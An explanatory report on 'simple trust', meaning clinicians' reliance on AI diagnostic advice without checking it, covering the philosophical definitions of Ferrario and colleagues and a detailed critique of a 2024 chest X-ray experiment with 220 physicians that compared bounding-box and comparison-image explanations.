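# Simple trust: measuring how clinicians rely on AI advice without checking it

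## What does it mean to trust an AI adviser without checking it?

Simple trust, a term from philosophy, means relying on an adviser without gathering further information about whether the adviser is right. It matters in medicine because clinicians now work with software that offers them diagnoses and doses. A 2024 experiment with 220 physicians measured simple trust as the speed at which a physician's diagnosis comes to match the AI's. Simple trust is different from gullibility and error, though it is easily confused with them.

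Suppose an emergency physician opens the chest X-ray of a man with a cough. She sees nothing definite and turns to a panel beside the image, where an AI program displays a reading of pneumonia in the right lower lobe. Four seconds later, she has accepted the diagnosis and is choosing an antibiotic.

The program is clinical decision support, meaning software that gives a clinician advice about a particular patient. The AI advice here is a diagnosis, but it could also be a dose. The physician relies on the program by acting on its advice, whatever she believes or feels about the software. She could have verified the advice first. Verification is any step that tests advice against the image, the record or another source, such as going back to the lower lobe to look for the shadow, pulling up last year's film, or asking a radiologist. She seems to have done none of this, though an observer who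 only timed her could not be sure.

Her final diagnosis now agrees with the program's advice, which is called alignment, but the advice may be wrong. If the patient has no pneumonia, she has overrelied by following wrong advice. If the program had been right and she had rejected its reading, she would have underrelied. Appropriate reliance means following advice when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. A negative consultation is a kind of overreliance in which wrong advice replaces the clinician's correct first judgment. Automation bias is a tendency to favour automated advice over contrary information or over one's own correct judgment, so a single quick acceptance does not establish it.

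Programs like this one often display an explanation with their advice. A local explanation describes why the AI gave this output for this case, such as a box around the suspicious part of the lung. A global explanation describes how the AI works in general, for instance that it compares each new image with typical examples of each disease. Ferrario and Loi, in *How Explainability Contributes to Trust in AI* (2022), point out that only a restricted class of models is simple enough for people to follow directly. People can follow a small decision tree, but arguably not one with a thousand nodes. For other models, developers use separate methods that approximate what the model does, so the box on the X-ray may be only an approximate guide to what drove the diagnosis.

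### The definition

The fullest statement of the concept comes from Ferrario, Loi and Viganò (2019), in *In AI We Trust Incrementally*, who wanted one set of definitions to cover trust between people and trust in machines. They start with two agents, X and Y, an action A that Y is to perform, a goal G that matters to X, and a context C. X simply trusts Y when two things are true:

- X is willing to rely on Y to perform A in pursuit of G.
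- X plans to do so without intentionally generating or processing further information about Y's capabilities to achieve G.

In the emergency department, X is the physician and Y the program. The action is reading the X-ray, the goal is a correct diagnosis for this man, and the context is a busy shift. Ferrario and colleagues call gathering further information "control", and in later papers "monitoring". In a clinic, it amounts to verification.

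In the 2019 definition, X *plans* not to check, so simple trust is an attitude at the moment of deciding, and what the physician then does is only evidence of it. The definition concerns only *further* information, so she can still simply trust the program today if she read a validation study of it last month or has worked with it for two years. That information must be about Y's capabilities, which leaves it unclear whether the most ordinary check, looking at the X-ray again, counts as gathering information about the program or only about the patient. Ferrario and Loi resolve this by counting as monitoring every activity that aims at validating the AI's output, including a conversation with a colleague. On that reading, a second look at the lower lobe is a check, and a physician who plans to take one does not simply trust the program.

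People skip the checks for different reasons. Some reasons are contingent, typically time pressure, as when a manager with a deadline gives a task to a new employee and hopes it goes well. Others are structural. A tourist who doesn't speak the local language follows a stranger's hand gestures to the hotel because he has no way to question the stranger further. A physician can face both kinds at once. She has no time to examine the program, and without training in data science she couldn't make much sense of its inner workings even if she had the time.

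Ferrario and colleagues call simple trust *non-cognitive* because it does not require a belief about the other party. Many other accounts of trust do require one, for instance that the other party is competent. Ferrario and colleagues use the example of a small child, who people readily say trusts its mother, although it seems far-fetched to credit the child with a sophisticated belief about her trustworthiness. Their definition therefore includes a willingness and a plan, but no belief. Someone who stops checking an adviser because they have good reason to think it competent still meets the definition, as the child does.

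### Trust with and without belief

Ferrario and colleagues bring belief back into their account of trust by first defining trustworthiness. Y is trustworthy for X when Y has properties that are objective reasons for X to rely on Y without control. *Reflective trust* is X's belief, which may be false, that Y is trustworthy, and its strength is X's confidence in that belief. X has *paradigmatic trust* when X holds this belief and is also willing to rely on Y without checking. Ferrario and colleagues suspect that this is what most people mean by trust.

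| | X believes Y is trustworthy | X does not believe this |
|---|---|---|
| **X is willing to rely on Y without checking** | Paradigmatic trust | Deviant simple trust |
| **X is not willing to rely on Y without checking** | Deviant reflective trust | No trust |

"Deviant" here means only that one half of the full form is missing. Two co-workers whose countries have been at war illustrate deviant reflective trust: each concludes from past work that the other is trustworthy, but neither can stop checking. The opposite case is a data scientist who helped build a company's AI product. She has every reason to believe that it predicts well. She also relies on it to serve the company's business goals, though she has no view on whether it will, because she does not know the business. One person can therefore trust the same program in different ways for different goals. A radiologist might have good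 reason to accept a program's findings on pneumonia but none to accept its findings on rib fractures.

Ferrario and colleagues treat the deviant cells as clearly possible concepts. They propose that real people occupy these cells, but only as a psychological hypothesis, which they do not test.

### Four physicians

Ferrario and Loi classify physicians in a similar table, but they ask whether the physician's belief that the AI is trustworthy is both justified and warranted, not just whether she holds it. The belief is justified if she has good grounds for it, and warranted if the AI's actual trustworthiness caused it.

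The trained physician rarely checks the system's advice because he has used it many times, knows the pattern of its errors and has gone through its internal logic with the engineers who designed it. The careful physician also has good grounds for his view of the system. He thinks it is useful as long as somebody supervises it, so he keeps checking for the errors a skilled doctor ought to catch. The naive physician checks as little as the trained one, but because a colleague casually recommended the system or because its interface is pleasant. The sceptical physician started the job a few days ago and has never used the system, so he has no view of it yet and checks its advice to form one.

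The trained physician and the naive one both accept the pneumonia diagnosis in four seconds. They differ in how they came to stop checking, but an observer can't see this from how they behave. This is a serious problem for anyone trying to judge the quality of a physician's trust from her behaviour in a single case.

The 2022 paper also describes simple trust more narrowly, as unmonitored reliance without any beliefs about trustworthiness. This fits some naive physicians and excludes the trained one. (A naive physician who has a groundless belief that the AI is trustworthy has unwarranted paradigmatic trust.) The rest of this report uses the wider 2019 sense, which covers everyone who plans not to check. It is more useful for reading experiments because experimenters can observe something of whether people check and much less of why.

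Not checking can also be reasonable on practical grounds. Ferrario and colleagues separate epistemic reasons to trust, which are evidence that the adviser is good, from pragmatic ones, which concern what the truster gains by trusting. The most common pragmatic reason with AI is that checking takes time and effort. A family deep in debt that urgently needs childcare may have reason to rely on a babysitter it knows nothing about. The sitter is then trustworthy *relative* to that family, though a richer household would have no reason to hire her. A clinic with no radiologist at night might likewise have reason to rely on a mediocre program. Ferrario and colleagues note that such reasons don't show the program is good, and add that the better moral goal is often to improve the alternatives, even if people then lose their reasons to trust the AI they have.

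### Why simple trust is not overreliance

Simple trust is a plan not to check an AI's advice, and overreliance is following wrong advice. Neither implies the other.

Suppose a program reads 98 of 100 X-rays correctly and a physician accepts every reading without checking it. She simply trusts the program 100 times and overrelies on it twice. Whether she is wrong to do so depends on how well she would check. If her checks would catch both errors and introduce none, she should check when she has time. If they would lead her to overrule five correct readings, her patients do better when she accepts the program's readings unchecked.

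*Finding Consensus on Trust in AI in Health Care* (Starke, Gille and colleagues, 2025) describes an approved system that comes close to this arrangement. It sorts chest X-rays into normal and possibly abnormal, reports the normal ones without a radiologist looking at them, and passes on the rest. In a test on about 10,000 X-rays from Finland, its sensitivity was 99.8 percent, so it would wrongly clear about two in every thousand abnormal scans. This high sensitivity came with a specificity of 36.4 percent, which meant that nearly two thirds of the normal scans still went to a radiologist. A hospital that uses the system this way simply trusts its "normal" reports, and the test results justify doing so. The system is cautious about calling a scan normal, and radiologists still read the scans it flags as possibly abnormal, where it is less reliable.

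Philosophers disagree about whether a physician is justified in accepting a diagnosis if the program is just as reliable but she has no idea that it is. Reliabilists hold that beliefs are justified when they come from a dependable process, so they would say she is justified, whatever she believes about the program, if anything. Internalists require the justification to be available to the physician herself, so on their view, as Ferrario and Loi note, simple trust without any belief behind it is unjustified. The patient is equally well off either way. But reliabilism does little to help a physician decide whether to check, because she would have to know that the program is reliable in order to apply it.

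Suppose a program that is right only about half the time happens to be right about the man with the cough, and the physician accepts its reading in four seconds. By the definition above, she has relied on it appropriately rather than overrelied, because the advice was correct. But nobody would recommend the habit, since it would lead her to follow wrong advice for about half of her next fifty patients. A single case is enough to score whether she was right to follow the advice, but judging whether it was wise not to check requires a series of cases, including some where the advice is wrong.

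Overreliance can also occur without simple trust. A physician may look at the image again, ask a colleague, and after ten minutes of checking still side with a program that is mistaken. But a physician who accepts everything unchecked will repeat every error the program makes, so unchecked reliance is worth measuring even though it is not itself a mistake.

### Trust as efficient reliance

Ferrario, one of the three philosophers behind the original definition, revised the approach in *Being Pragmatic About Reliance and Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (December 2025). The paper treats reliance as the basic relation and trust as a quantity that belongs to it. On this view, any reliance involves some trust, and the question becomes how much.

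Ferrario's example is Bob, a lung specialist in a busy hospital who uses an AI to decide whether X-rays show COVID-19. Bob relies on it appropriately, following its advice when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. But this takes him a lot of work. He compares the system's documentation with the latest research, interrupts colleagues on their rounds for second opinions, and has had a data engineer build him an interface for inspecting technical details. His colleagues do as well as he does with far less effort. We would naturally say that they trust the AI more than Bob does, so Ferrario proposes that trust measures how efficiently a person relies on an AI.

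The level of trust, *T*(*m*, *s*), depends on how much X monitors Y (*m*) and on the "stakes" (*s*). In this theory, the stakes are the gain X expects from relying on Y, net of possible losses, and they grow as X becomes more confident that Y will succeed. Other things equal, trust rises with the stakes and falls as monitoring rises, a relation between trust and monitoring that the philosopher Mariarosaria Taddeo had formalised in 2010.

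The factor *s* matters in hospitals. Suppose Bob's hospital requires him to run a fixed series of checks on every case. Under the 2019 definition he could not simply trust the AI, because he plans to check. On the newer account his trust can still grow, because his confidence can grow while the checks stay the same. The time Bob spends checking with his special interface lowers his trust on that occasion, but what he learns may justify fewer checks, and so more trust, next month.

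Ferrario wants reliance on AI to be appropriate, efficient and calibrated, so high trust is not good in itself. Reliance is calibrated when the system's objective capabilities cause people to rely on it. The naive physician's reliance is very efficient, but it is not calibrated and sooner or later it will be inappropriate. If he gets through a week without harm, that may be luck, since Ferrario allows that reliance can be appropriate by accident. A physician at work usually cannot tell whether her reliance is appropriate, because if she already had the true diagnosis she would not need the AI. Experimenters can tell because they choose cases whose answers they know.

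The newer account is easier to use for measurement because time and effort leave traces, unlike a plan in somebody's head. But a short consultation can mean either little monitoring or fast monitoring, and applying the theory also requires an estimate of the physician's confidence. Ferrario concedes that the theory does not yet explain in detail how people form that confidence, and that nobody has yet tested its quantitative framework systematically.

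### Whether reliance on a machine is trust at all

Some philosophers think it is a mistake to speak of trusting AI at all. *In AI We Trust* (Ryan, 2020) responds to a European Commission expert group that wanted AI technology itself, and not only the people behind it, to be trustworthy. Ryan says that when one person trusts another, the truster has confidence in the other party, believes them competent, and is vulnerable to what they do. All of this can be true when the other party is an AI. But the accounts of trust that Ryan takes seriously also require the other party to be moved by goodwill or by a sense of what they owe the truster, who may feel betrayed if they fail. A program has no goodwill, and nobody can hold it responsible. AI does satisfy a "rational" account, on which trusting is just predicting that the other will perform, but Ryan calls this reliance, not trust. He thinks confusing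 the two is harmful because it encourages people to see machines as human and draws responsibility away from those who develop and use them.

Others reach similar conclusions with different arguments. Al argues in *Is it possible to trust Artificial Intelligence (AI)?* that trust has a specific function that is absent between humans and AI. In *Before and beyond trust*, Kerasidou, Kerasidou and colleagues are concerned more with the public than with physicians, and call a focus on trust ineffective at best.

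Most defenders of trust in AI concede something to the critics. The ethics review *Beyond the algorithm* reports a middle position from the philosopher Ramón Alvarado. He argues that because AI systems produce information, they could deserve only epistemic trust, the kind we give a source of information purely for its capacities as a source. He leaves open whether they deserve even that. *Trust in Medical AI*, a paper on diabetes apps, distinguishes trust among humans from trust between humans and AI but argues that both share a core that includes reliance and vulnerability. *Intentional machines* defends a notion of trust in medical AI against the charges that such trust is confused and that it is dangerous.

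Ferrario replies more directly that philosophers have not agreed on what trust between people is, so no one is entitled to pick one account and declare that machines don't meet it. The goodwill account also has a well-known problem, because a confidence trickster relies on his victim's goodwill without trusting the victim.

This debate matters less for simple trust than its intensity suggests. The definition doesn't mention goodwill, obligation or betrayal, so simple trust requires none of the qualities that Ryan finds missing in machines. He would presumably call it reliance that somebody does not intend to check, but that label would not change what the physician did with her four-second diagnosis. His worry about responsibility still applies. If the man with the cough has no pneumonia, the program cannot answer for the mistake, and calling it a trusted adviser should not obscure who is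 responsible.

The disagreement also makes research harder. Starke and colleagues, a panel of 18 experts from fields including medicine, computer science and philosophy, found no consensus across disciplines on what trust in AI means, and they warn that researchers who use the word may misunderstand one another. Physicians who fill in a questionnaire about how much they trust a program are likely to interpret the word differently too. It is easier to agree on what counts as reopening an image before accepting a diagnosis.

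## What did the chest radiograph experiment do, and what did it find?

In the experiment behind the simple trust metric, researchers gave physicians chest X-rays with a known diagnosis, added AI advice that was sometimes wrong, and recorded what the physicians did. This design avoids the argument over the word "trust". When the advice was right, physicians diagnosed correctly more often if a box marked the suspicious part of the image than if they saw a typical image for comparison. When the advice was wrong, they were right only about a quarter of the time with either kind of explanation.

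The journal *Radiology* published the experiment in November 2024. Drew Prinster and Amama Mahmood, doctoral students in computer science at Johns Hopkins University, led the analysis, according to *Incorrect AI Advice Influences Diagnostic Decisions* (2024), a press release from the journal's owner, the Radiological Society of North America (RSNA).

### The physicians and the advice

Prinster, Mahmood and colleagues ran the study online between April and September 2022. They recruited US physicians through medical school mailing lists and personal emails, and gave each a $10 gift card. They excluded 54 of the 274 participants for missing attention checks, which probably removed some of the people least inclined to check advice. The remaining 220 were 132 radiologists and 88 physicians in internal or emergency medicine, who also read chest X-rays but have less training in reading them. Of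 the 220, 166 were residents, meaning doctors still training in their specialty, and the median time in practice was three years.

Every physician worked through the same eight cases, six with correct advice and two with wrong advice. The researchers randomly chose which two for each physician, so the same X-ray came with correct advice for some and wrong advice for others. This kept the wrong advice from falling systematically on the harder images. The researchers also randomly assigned each physician to see either local explanations (boxes) or global explanations (comparison images) in all eight cases. Judging by the number of readings, about 97 physicians saw boxes and about 120 saw comparison images.

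Radiologists, rather than a working AI, wrote both the correct and the wrong advice. The advice and the cases came from an earlier experiment, *Do as AI say* (Gaube, Suresh and colleagues, 2021), which used X-rays from a public database of images from a Boston hospital. The radiologists supported each wrong diagnosis with plausible findings, and six more radiologists helped to make sure that both versions were believable. For the 2024 study, three radiologists on the team drew the boxes and chose the comparison images. The participants read that all this came from "ChestAId", a deep-learning tool that performed about as well as experts in the field.

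Each piece of advice also had a confidence level between 65 and 94 percent. At 80 percent or more, the box was tighter, or the comparison image was a more classic example of the disease. Below that, the box was looser or the example subtler. The confidence levels averaged about 80 percent, close to the 75 percent of advice that was correct, but the researchers drew each level at random, so physicians could not use it to tell correct advice from incorrect advice.

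### One case as the physician saw it

One patient was a 63-year-old man who had come to the emergency department with a cough. The physician first read a short note with this history. She then had to open his X-ray in a working image viewer like the ones hospitals use, and could study it for as long as she liked.

When she was ready, the advice appeared next to the X-ray. It gave a diagnosis of pneumonia in the right upper lobe, with written findings and a confidence level. In the local group, she saw a labelled box marking the part of the lung that had supposedly led to the diagnosis. In the global group, she saw her patient's X-ray beside a typical X-ray of the same disease, with a note that the AI had found the two similar. She could click a button to return to the viewer at any time.

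She could accept the advice as it stood, edit it, or reject it and write her own diagnosis. She then rated her confidence in her answer from 0 to 100 percent, and rated whether the advice had been useful and whether she would consult this assistant again.

The man did have pneumonia in the right upper lobe, so the physician who accepted this advice was right. But 45 of the physicians who read his X-ray were advised that he had pulmonary venous congestion, in which blood backs up in the veins of the lungs. Of these, 24 still concluded that he had pneumonia, the best result physicians achieved with wrong advice on any of the eight cases.

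In the published procedure, physicians don't record their own diagnosis before they see the advice. If a physician's final diagnosis was venous congestion, she may have recognised the pneumonia and then changed her mind because of the advice, or she may never have recognised it. Only the first would be a negative consultation, and the experiment provides no way to determine which happened.

### Accuracy and time

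The 220 physicians produced 1,735 readings that the researchers could analyse.

| | Box on the image (local) | Comparison image (global) |
|---|---|---|
| **Right diagnosis after correct advice** | 541 of 583 (92.8%) | 617 of 723 (85.3%) |
| **Right diagnosis after wrong advice** | 45 of 191 (23.6%) | 62 of 238 (26.1%) |
| **Mean time on correct advice** | 19.0 seconds | 22.7 seconds |
| **Mean time on wrong advice** | 19.6 seconds | 23.5 seconds |

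The largest difference in the table is between correct and wrong advice. On the same eight X-rays, physicians got 89 percent of diagnoses right after correct advice and 25 percent after wrong advice. Not every mistake after wrong advice was overreliance, because a physician who rejected the advice and then made a different mistake was also scored as wrong. The share who followed the wrong advice was therefore at most 75 percent.

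When the advice was correct, boxes cut the error rate by half, from 14.7 to 7.2 percent. In a statistical model that accounted for repeated readings by the same physician and for characteristics such as specialty and experience, the odds of a right diagnosis were about 2.4 times as high with a box. A gap this large would very rarely arise by chance (adjusted P < 0.001).

When the advice was wrong, physicians who saw boxes were right slightly less often, but a difference this size could easily arise by chance (P = 0.39). The researchers also report a statistically significant interaction, meaning that the effect of the boxes depended on whether the advice was correct. Most of the difference between the two effects comes from the clear benefit of boxes with correct advice, so the interaction does not show that boxes did harm when the advice was wrong.

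Boxes also reduced the time physicians spent on each case by an estimated 17 percent, or about four seconds. The researchers detected no difference in how long physicians considered right and wrong advice, so on average physicians did not slow down much when the advice was wrong. The researchers combined agreement and time to calculate the simple trust metric, which was higher with boxes even when the advice was wrong.

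### Confidence and expertise

When the AI's advice was correct, the benefit of boxes over comparison images varied with the physician's specialty and the AI's stated confidence. Physicians who were not radiologists benefited only when the stated confidence was high, when their odds of a correct diagnosis were about five times as high with a box as with a comparison image. At low confidence, the two explanations worked equally well for them. Radiologists clearly benefited when the stated confidence was low, with odds about three times as high with a box. At high confidence, the estimate for radiologists still favoured boxes, but the difference could be due to chance.

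The researchers suggest that boxes shown with high confidence especially sway non-radiologists, and that radiologists are especially sceptical of a comparison image when the AI is unsure. Both ideas are plausible, but the design can't test them because the picture changed along with the stated confidence. A radiologist who saw "68 percent" beside a subtle example may have distrusted the percentage or just found the example unconvincing. The overall pattern was also only narrowly statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons (adjusted P = 0.04), so it needs to be replicated before anyone designs software around it.

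### What the physicians thought of the advice

The kind of explanation had no detectable effect on how useful physicians found the advice or how confident they were in their diagnoses. They rated advice with boxes slightly more useful, but the difference was not statistically significant even before correction for multiple comparisons (P = 0.07). The AI's stated confidence did not detectably affect either rating.

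Physicians rated correct advice as more useful than wrong advice. The difference was 1.23 points for radiologists and 0.39 points for the other physicians, on a scale from −4 to 4. Both groups were also more confident in their final diagnosis after correct advice. They seem to have had some sense of when the advice was wrong, radiologists more than the others, but usually not enough to reach the right diagnosis.

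The researchers' conclusion that explanations affected physicians without their being aware of it is slightly stronger than the data allow. Nobody asked the physicians whether the boxes had influenced them, and each physician saw only one kind of explanation, so they had nothing to compare it with. The safer conclusion is that a study with only opinion ratings would have missed the effect on accuracy. The experiment never offered anyone a choice between local and global AI advice, so it doesn't support the headline *Radiologists prefer local AI advice over global*, which ran on the radiology news site AuntMinnie.

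### How much the cases differed

The experiment used only eight cases, and one of them accounts for half of the mistakes physicians made after correct advice (74 of 148). The patient had a broken rib, and many physicians underrelied on the advice. When it gave the correct diagnosis, only 46 percent of those shown a comparison image and 64 percent of those shown a box gave that diagnosis as their answer. The wrong advice for the same X-ray was a pulmonary nodule, a small round spot in the lung, and only 8 of the 58 physicians who received it found the fracture. Participants in an earlier study by Gaube and colleagues had also struggled with this image, and that study suggests they may have mistaken overlapping ribs for a nodule. Magnifying the image and adjusting its contrast should have revealed the break.

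A box had an obvious advantage here because it showed where to look. It had the same advantage for a patient with a hiatus hernia, in which part of the stomach pushes up into the chest. The hernia lay behind the heart, where readers of X-rays often miss things. After correct advice, 97 percent of physicians with a box diagnosed it, against 80 percent with a comparison image. The box made no such difference for the man with the cough, whom 94 percent diagnosed correctly with it and 96 percent without it. Boxes would still show an overall benefit if the broken rib case were excluded, with accuracy after correct advice at about 97 percent, against 91 percent with comparison images.

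When the advice was wrong, neither group did consistently better. Physicians with boxes did worse than those with comparison images on four of the cases and better on the other four. On a normal X-ray that the advice called pneumonia, 6 of 28 physicians with a box recognised it as normal, against 11 of 28 with a comparison image. On the broken rib, 6 of 27 were right with a box, against 2 of 31 with a comparison image.

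Such small groups leave more room for chance than the published standard errors suggest. Of 28 physicians, 11 recognised the normal X-ray. The published standard error for that proportion is 1.19 percentage points, but the usual formula for 28 readings gives about 9. The published figures match the formula's results if one uses all 1,735 readings in the study instead of the 28 in the group. The main results come from a separate statistical model, so this does not undermine them, but the published standard errors are not reliable for comparing single cases.

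### What the design cannot show

Only 429 of the 1,735 readings came with wrong advice, about two per physician, and the researchers acknowledge that this may have been too few to detect a difference between the explanations. By a rough calculation from the raw counts, which treats every reading as independent, boxes could have lowered accuracy after wrong advice by as much as 11 percentage points or raised it by as much as 6. The experiment therefore does not establish that boxes are harmless when the AI is wrong. Even with a loss of 11 points, physicians would still make more right diagnoses with boxes than with comparison images if the AI was right more than about 60 percent of the time and the gain on correct advice stayed at 7.5 points. Boxes would then be the better choice if every mistake mattered equally.

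No physician read these X-rays without AI advice, so the experiment also can't show how much the advice helped or hurt. One patient had a collapsed left lung, which physicians diagnosed in 93 percent of readings after correct advice and 19 percent after wrong advice. If 90 percent of physicians would have found it unaided, the correct advice barely helped and the wrong advice did great harm. If only 25 percent would have found it, the correct advice helped a great deal and the wrong advice did little harm.

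The experiment differed from clinical work in ways that could have pushed the results in either direction. No patient would suffer from a mistake, so the physicians may have been less careful than they are at work. They also had no other patients waiting, so they may have had more time than usual to check the advice. And they used the tool for only eight cases, while a physician who works with a program for months can learn where it fails.

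The labels "local" and "global" can also make the result sound more general than it is. *Explainability and AI Confidence in Clinical Decision Support Systems* (2025), a study of software for breast cancer care, classifies explanations that use typical examples as local because they too concern an individual prediction. The comparison image fits that description, since it came with a statement that the AI had found this patient's X-ray similar to it. The two displays also differed in other ways, as the box pointed to a place on the image, while the comparison gave the physician a second image to look at. The experiment compared only boxes with comparison images, and other local or global explanations might have different effects.

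All 220 physicians in the 2024 experiment saw an explanation with every piece of advice, so the experiment could not show whether explanations made them more likely to accept wrong advice. *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays* (Gaube, Suresh and colleagues, 2023), an earlier study, did compare marked X-rays with unmarked ones, but only with correct advice. *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* (Jackson, Brown and colleagues, 2026), a review of 45 studies, incorrectly lists the 2024 experiment among three that found clinicians accepted wrong advice more often with explanations than without them.

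## How is simple trust calculated, and does quick agreement show that nobody checked?

Simple trust is a physician's agreement with AI advice divided by the number of seconds she spends considering it. In the chest X-ray experiment, the score was higher with boxes than with comparison images, even when the advice was wrong. But quick agreement does not show that a physician failed to check the advice. She may have made the same diagnosis before the advice appeared, or the box may have helped her check the advice faster.

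### The formula

The time in the metric is how long a physician considers the advice before moving on, so it leaves out her first look at the X-ray. The researchers define simple trust as percent alignment per second, which is positive if her final diagnosis agrees with the advice and negative if it diverges:

*simple trust = alignment with the advice (%) ÷ time spent considering it (seconds)*

The simplest coding that fits this description counts full agreement as 100 percent and full disagreement as −100 percent. It gives values like these:

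| Physician's decision | Time on the advice | Simple trust |
|---|---|---|
| Accepts | 5 seconds | +20 |
| Accepts | 10 seconds | +10 |
| Accepts | 20 seconds | +5 |
| Accepts | 100 seconds | +1 |
| Rejects | 100 seconds | −1 |
| Rejects | 20 seconds | −5 |

A score near zero means that the physician took a long time to decide, whether or not she agreed with the AI. RSNA's press release described simple trust as "how quickly a user agreed or disagreed with AI advice", which is easy to misread because quick agreement and quick disagreement are at opposite ends of the scale.

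The researchers leave the details of the coding to an appendix. In the main text, they don't specify the score for partial agreement, although physicians could edit the advice as well as accept or reject it. Suppose the program reports pneumonia in the right upper lobe and the physician changes "upper" to "lower". She agrees about the disease but not its location, so her score could reasonably be positive or negative. The researchers also don't say in the main text whether the timer kept running when a physician went back to the image viewer.

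### How much boxes raised the score

Across all readings, simple trust was an estimated 1.32 percent per second higher with boxes than with comparison images (adjusted P = 0.048). When the researchers analysed correct and wrong advice separately, the estimated difference was 1.37 for correct advice (adjusted P < 0.001) and 1.32 for wrong advice (adjusted P = 0.03).

An increase of 1.32 percent per second can reflect a harmless gain in speed or a serious rise in overreliance. A physician who accepts the advice in 20 seconds scores 5, and she would score 1.32 more by accepting it in just under 16 seconds, which would not change any patient's diagnosis. A group of physicians who all take 20 seconds would also score 1.32 more, on average, if 13 in every 100 of them switched from rejecting the advice to accepting it, which would change 13 diagnoses.

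The overall result only just reached statistical significance after correction for multiple comparisons, so it matters whether the researchers planned the metric in advance. They registered the study, but the hypothesis in their article concerns diagnostic performance, confidence and the usefulness of the advice. They introduce simple trust separately, as a mechanism that could explain the main results, and don't state in the main text whether it was part of the registered plan. If they devised it after seeing the data, they could have combined agreement and speed in many other ways, and the correction would not account for the versions they did not use. By contrast, the registry entry for *Human Experts and Artificial Intelligence*, another experiment with radiologists, lists the radiologists' time and effort per case, with and without AI, as secondary outcomes.

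The overall estimate is also less certain than the one for correct advice alone (unadjusted P = 0.007 against P < 0.001), although it draws on more readings. One possible reason is that the full model included interactions between the experimental conditions, so the coefficient for boxes can describe their effect in one condition, such as wrong advice, instead of an average over all readings. That would also explain why the overall estimate and the estimate for wrong advice are both 1.32. If so, the experiment has two findings about simple trust, one for correct advice and one for wrong advice, and the "overall" result mostly repeats the finding for wrong advice.

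### Separating agreement from time

The published averages give a rough idea of where the higher scores came from. When the advice was correct, any correct diagnosis agreed with it. About 85 percent of physicians with comparison images agreed and 15 percent did not, so net alignment was about 71 percent. Dividing that by their average time of 22.7 seconds gives a score of 3.1, and the same calculation for boxes gives 4.5. The difference of 1.4 is close to the published estimate of 1.37, though a ratio of averages is only a crude substitute for the average of individual ratios.

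If physicians with comparison images had worked as fast as those with boxes, with no change in accuracy, their score would have risen from 3.1 to 3.7. The rest of the difference between the groups comes from the additional correct diagnoses. When the advice is correct, the metric mostly restates two results the researchers had already reported, better accuracy and shorter times.

When the advice is correct, simple trust is calculated from accuracy and speed. A higher score therefore can't explain why boxes made physicians faster and more accurate, although the researchers suggest that physicians improved because they placed more simple trust in the boxes. To test that explanation, researchers would need a measure of checking that they could calculate without knowing the physician's final answer.

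The result for wrong advice is more informative, because physicians who agree with wrong advice are less accurate. If 75 percent of physicians accept the wrong advice and 25 percent reject it, whichever explanation they see, net alignment is 50 percent in both groups. The score is then about 2.1 with comparison images, where the average time is 23.5 seconds, and about 2.6 with boxes, where it is 19.55 seconds. The difference in time alone raises simple trust by roughly a third of the published difference, even though the same share of physicians follow the wrong advice.

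The small difference in accuracy doesn't fully explain the published difference in scores of 1.32. If every physician who missed the right diagnosis had followed the wrong advice, the difference in scores would be about 0.7, or roughly half the published figure. The averages don't show where the rest comes from. It could come from physicians with comparison images who rejected the advice but then made a different mistake, from a few very quick acceptances, or from the model's adjustments for the physicians' characteristics.

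So "more simple trust in wrong advice" does not mean that more physicians accepted wrong advice. The researchers write only that boxes *could* worsen overreliance.

### When the physician already agrees

Suppose a radiologist studies the X-ray of the man with the cough for three minutes and settles on pneumonia before asking the program for advice. The program also suggests pneumonia, and she accepts its answer after four seconds. Her score is +25, the same as that of a colleague who had no idea what was wrong and accepted the program's answer without checking it.

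The radiologist checked the program's advice against her own reading, which she had made before the advice arrived and the clock started, so she did not defer to the program. Unless the researchers record a first diagnosis from each physician, they cannot tell her apart from her colleague. In their review *Measurement of Trust in Automation*, Kohn, de Visser and colleagues (2021) note that some experimenters count a person as complying only when the person follows advice that differs from their own earlier choice. By that rule, the radiologist's agreement after four seconds would not count as compliance.

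A physician can reach a diagnosis independently and still leave part of the AI's advice unchecked. Earlier research cited in *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) found that people who agree with an AI's conclusion can scrutinise its reasoning less. The radiologist, for example, might not read the program's written findings, which could wrongly list a second abnormality.

This objection applies more to the scores themselves than to the difference between the two groups. The researchers assigned explanations at random, so about as many physicians in each group should have made the right diagnosis before they saw the advice. Their quick agreement would raise the scores in both groups. It could add to the difference only if a box helped them see sooner that the program had given the same diagnosis. That is quite likely, since a radiologist who has already found the pneumonia can recognise a box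 around it at a glance.

Early agreement is also less of a problem when the advice is wrong, because fewer physicians would have made the same mistake on their own. Some probably did, since the advice was wrong in believable ways. For example, a physician who mistook overlapping ribs for a nodule would have seen advice that matched her own reading.

### Quicker to read, or quicker to check?

A box marks an X-ray the physician has already seen, while a comparison image is a second X-ray that takes time to look at even if she doesn't intend to check anything. The two groups differed by an average of about four seconds, which is not much longer than a careful glance at another image.

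The form of an explanation can affect response times in other settings too. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), people answered much more slowly when a large language model's explanation was extremely persuasive. The researchers started timing only once the whole explanation was on the screen, which should have removed some of the reading time. Response times still varied widely from person to person. People also relied on the AI more with some explanations than with others, without a matching change in their overall accuracy.

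A box might also speed up the check. According to *In Search of Verifiability* (2023), explanations that let a person verify AI advice quickly can help the person and the AI do better together than either would alone. A box can do this by showing the physician where to look. If the program reports pneumonia in the right upper lobe and the marked area is clear, she may need only a few seconds to see the mistake. In *Examining explainable artificial intelligence in TNM staging with PET-CT*, a study of software that helps judge how far a cancer has spread, explanations that pointed to image features helped readers detect local errors because they could verify the lesion. These explanations were less useful for judging how the software had arrived at the cancer's stage.

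Only about a quarter of physicians with boxes gave the right diagnosis after wrong advice, much the same as with comparison images. The boxes may have helped physicians check faster and just as well, or physicians may have checked less. The result shows that most physicians did not use the boxes to discover that the advice was wrong.

The relation between time spent on the advice and accuracy varied from case to case. On the normal X-ray that the advice called pneumonia, physicians with boxes recognised the X-ray as normal less often and spent 16 seconds on the advice, against 30 seconds for those with comparison images, as one would expect if boxes discouraged checking. But when the advice for the man with the cough was wrong, physicians with comparison images spent less time on it than those with boxes (16 seconds against 23), and more of them correctly diagnosed his pneumonia (58 percent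 against 48). Perhaps many of the physicians had already seen the pneumonia and needed little time to dismiss the advice.

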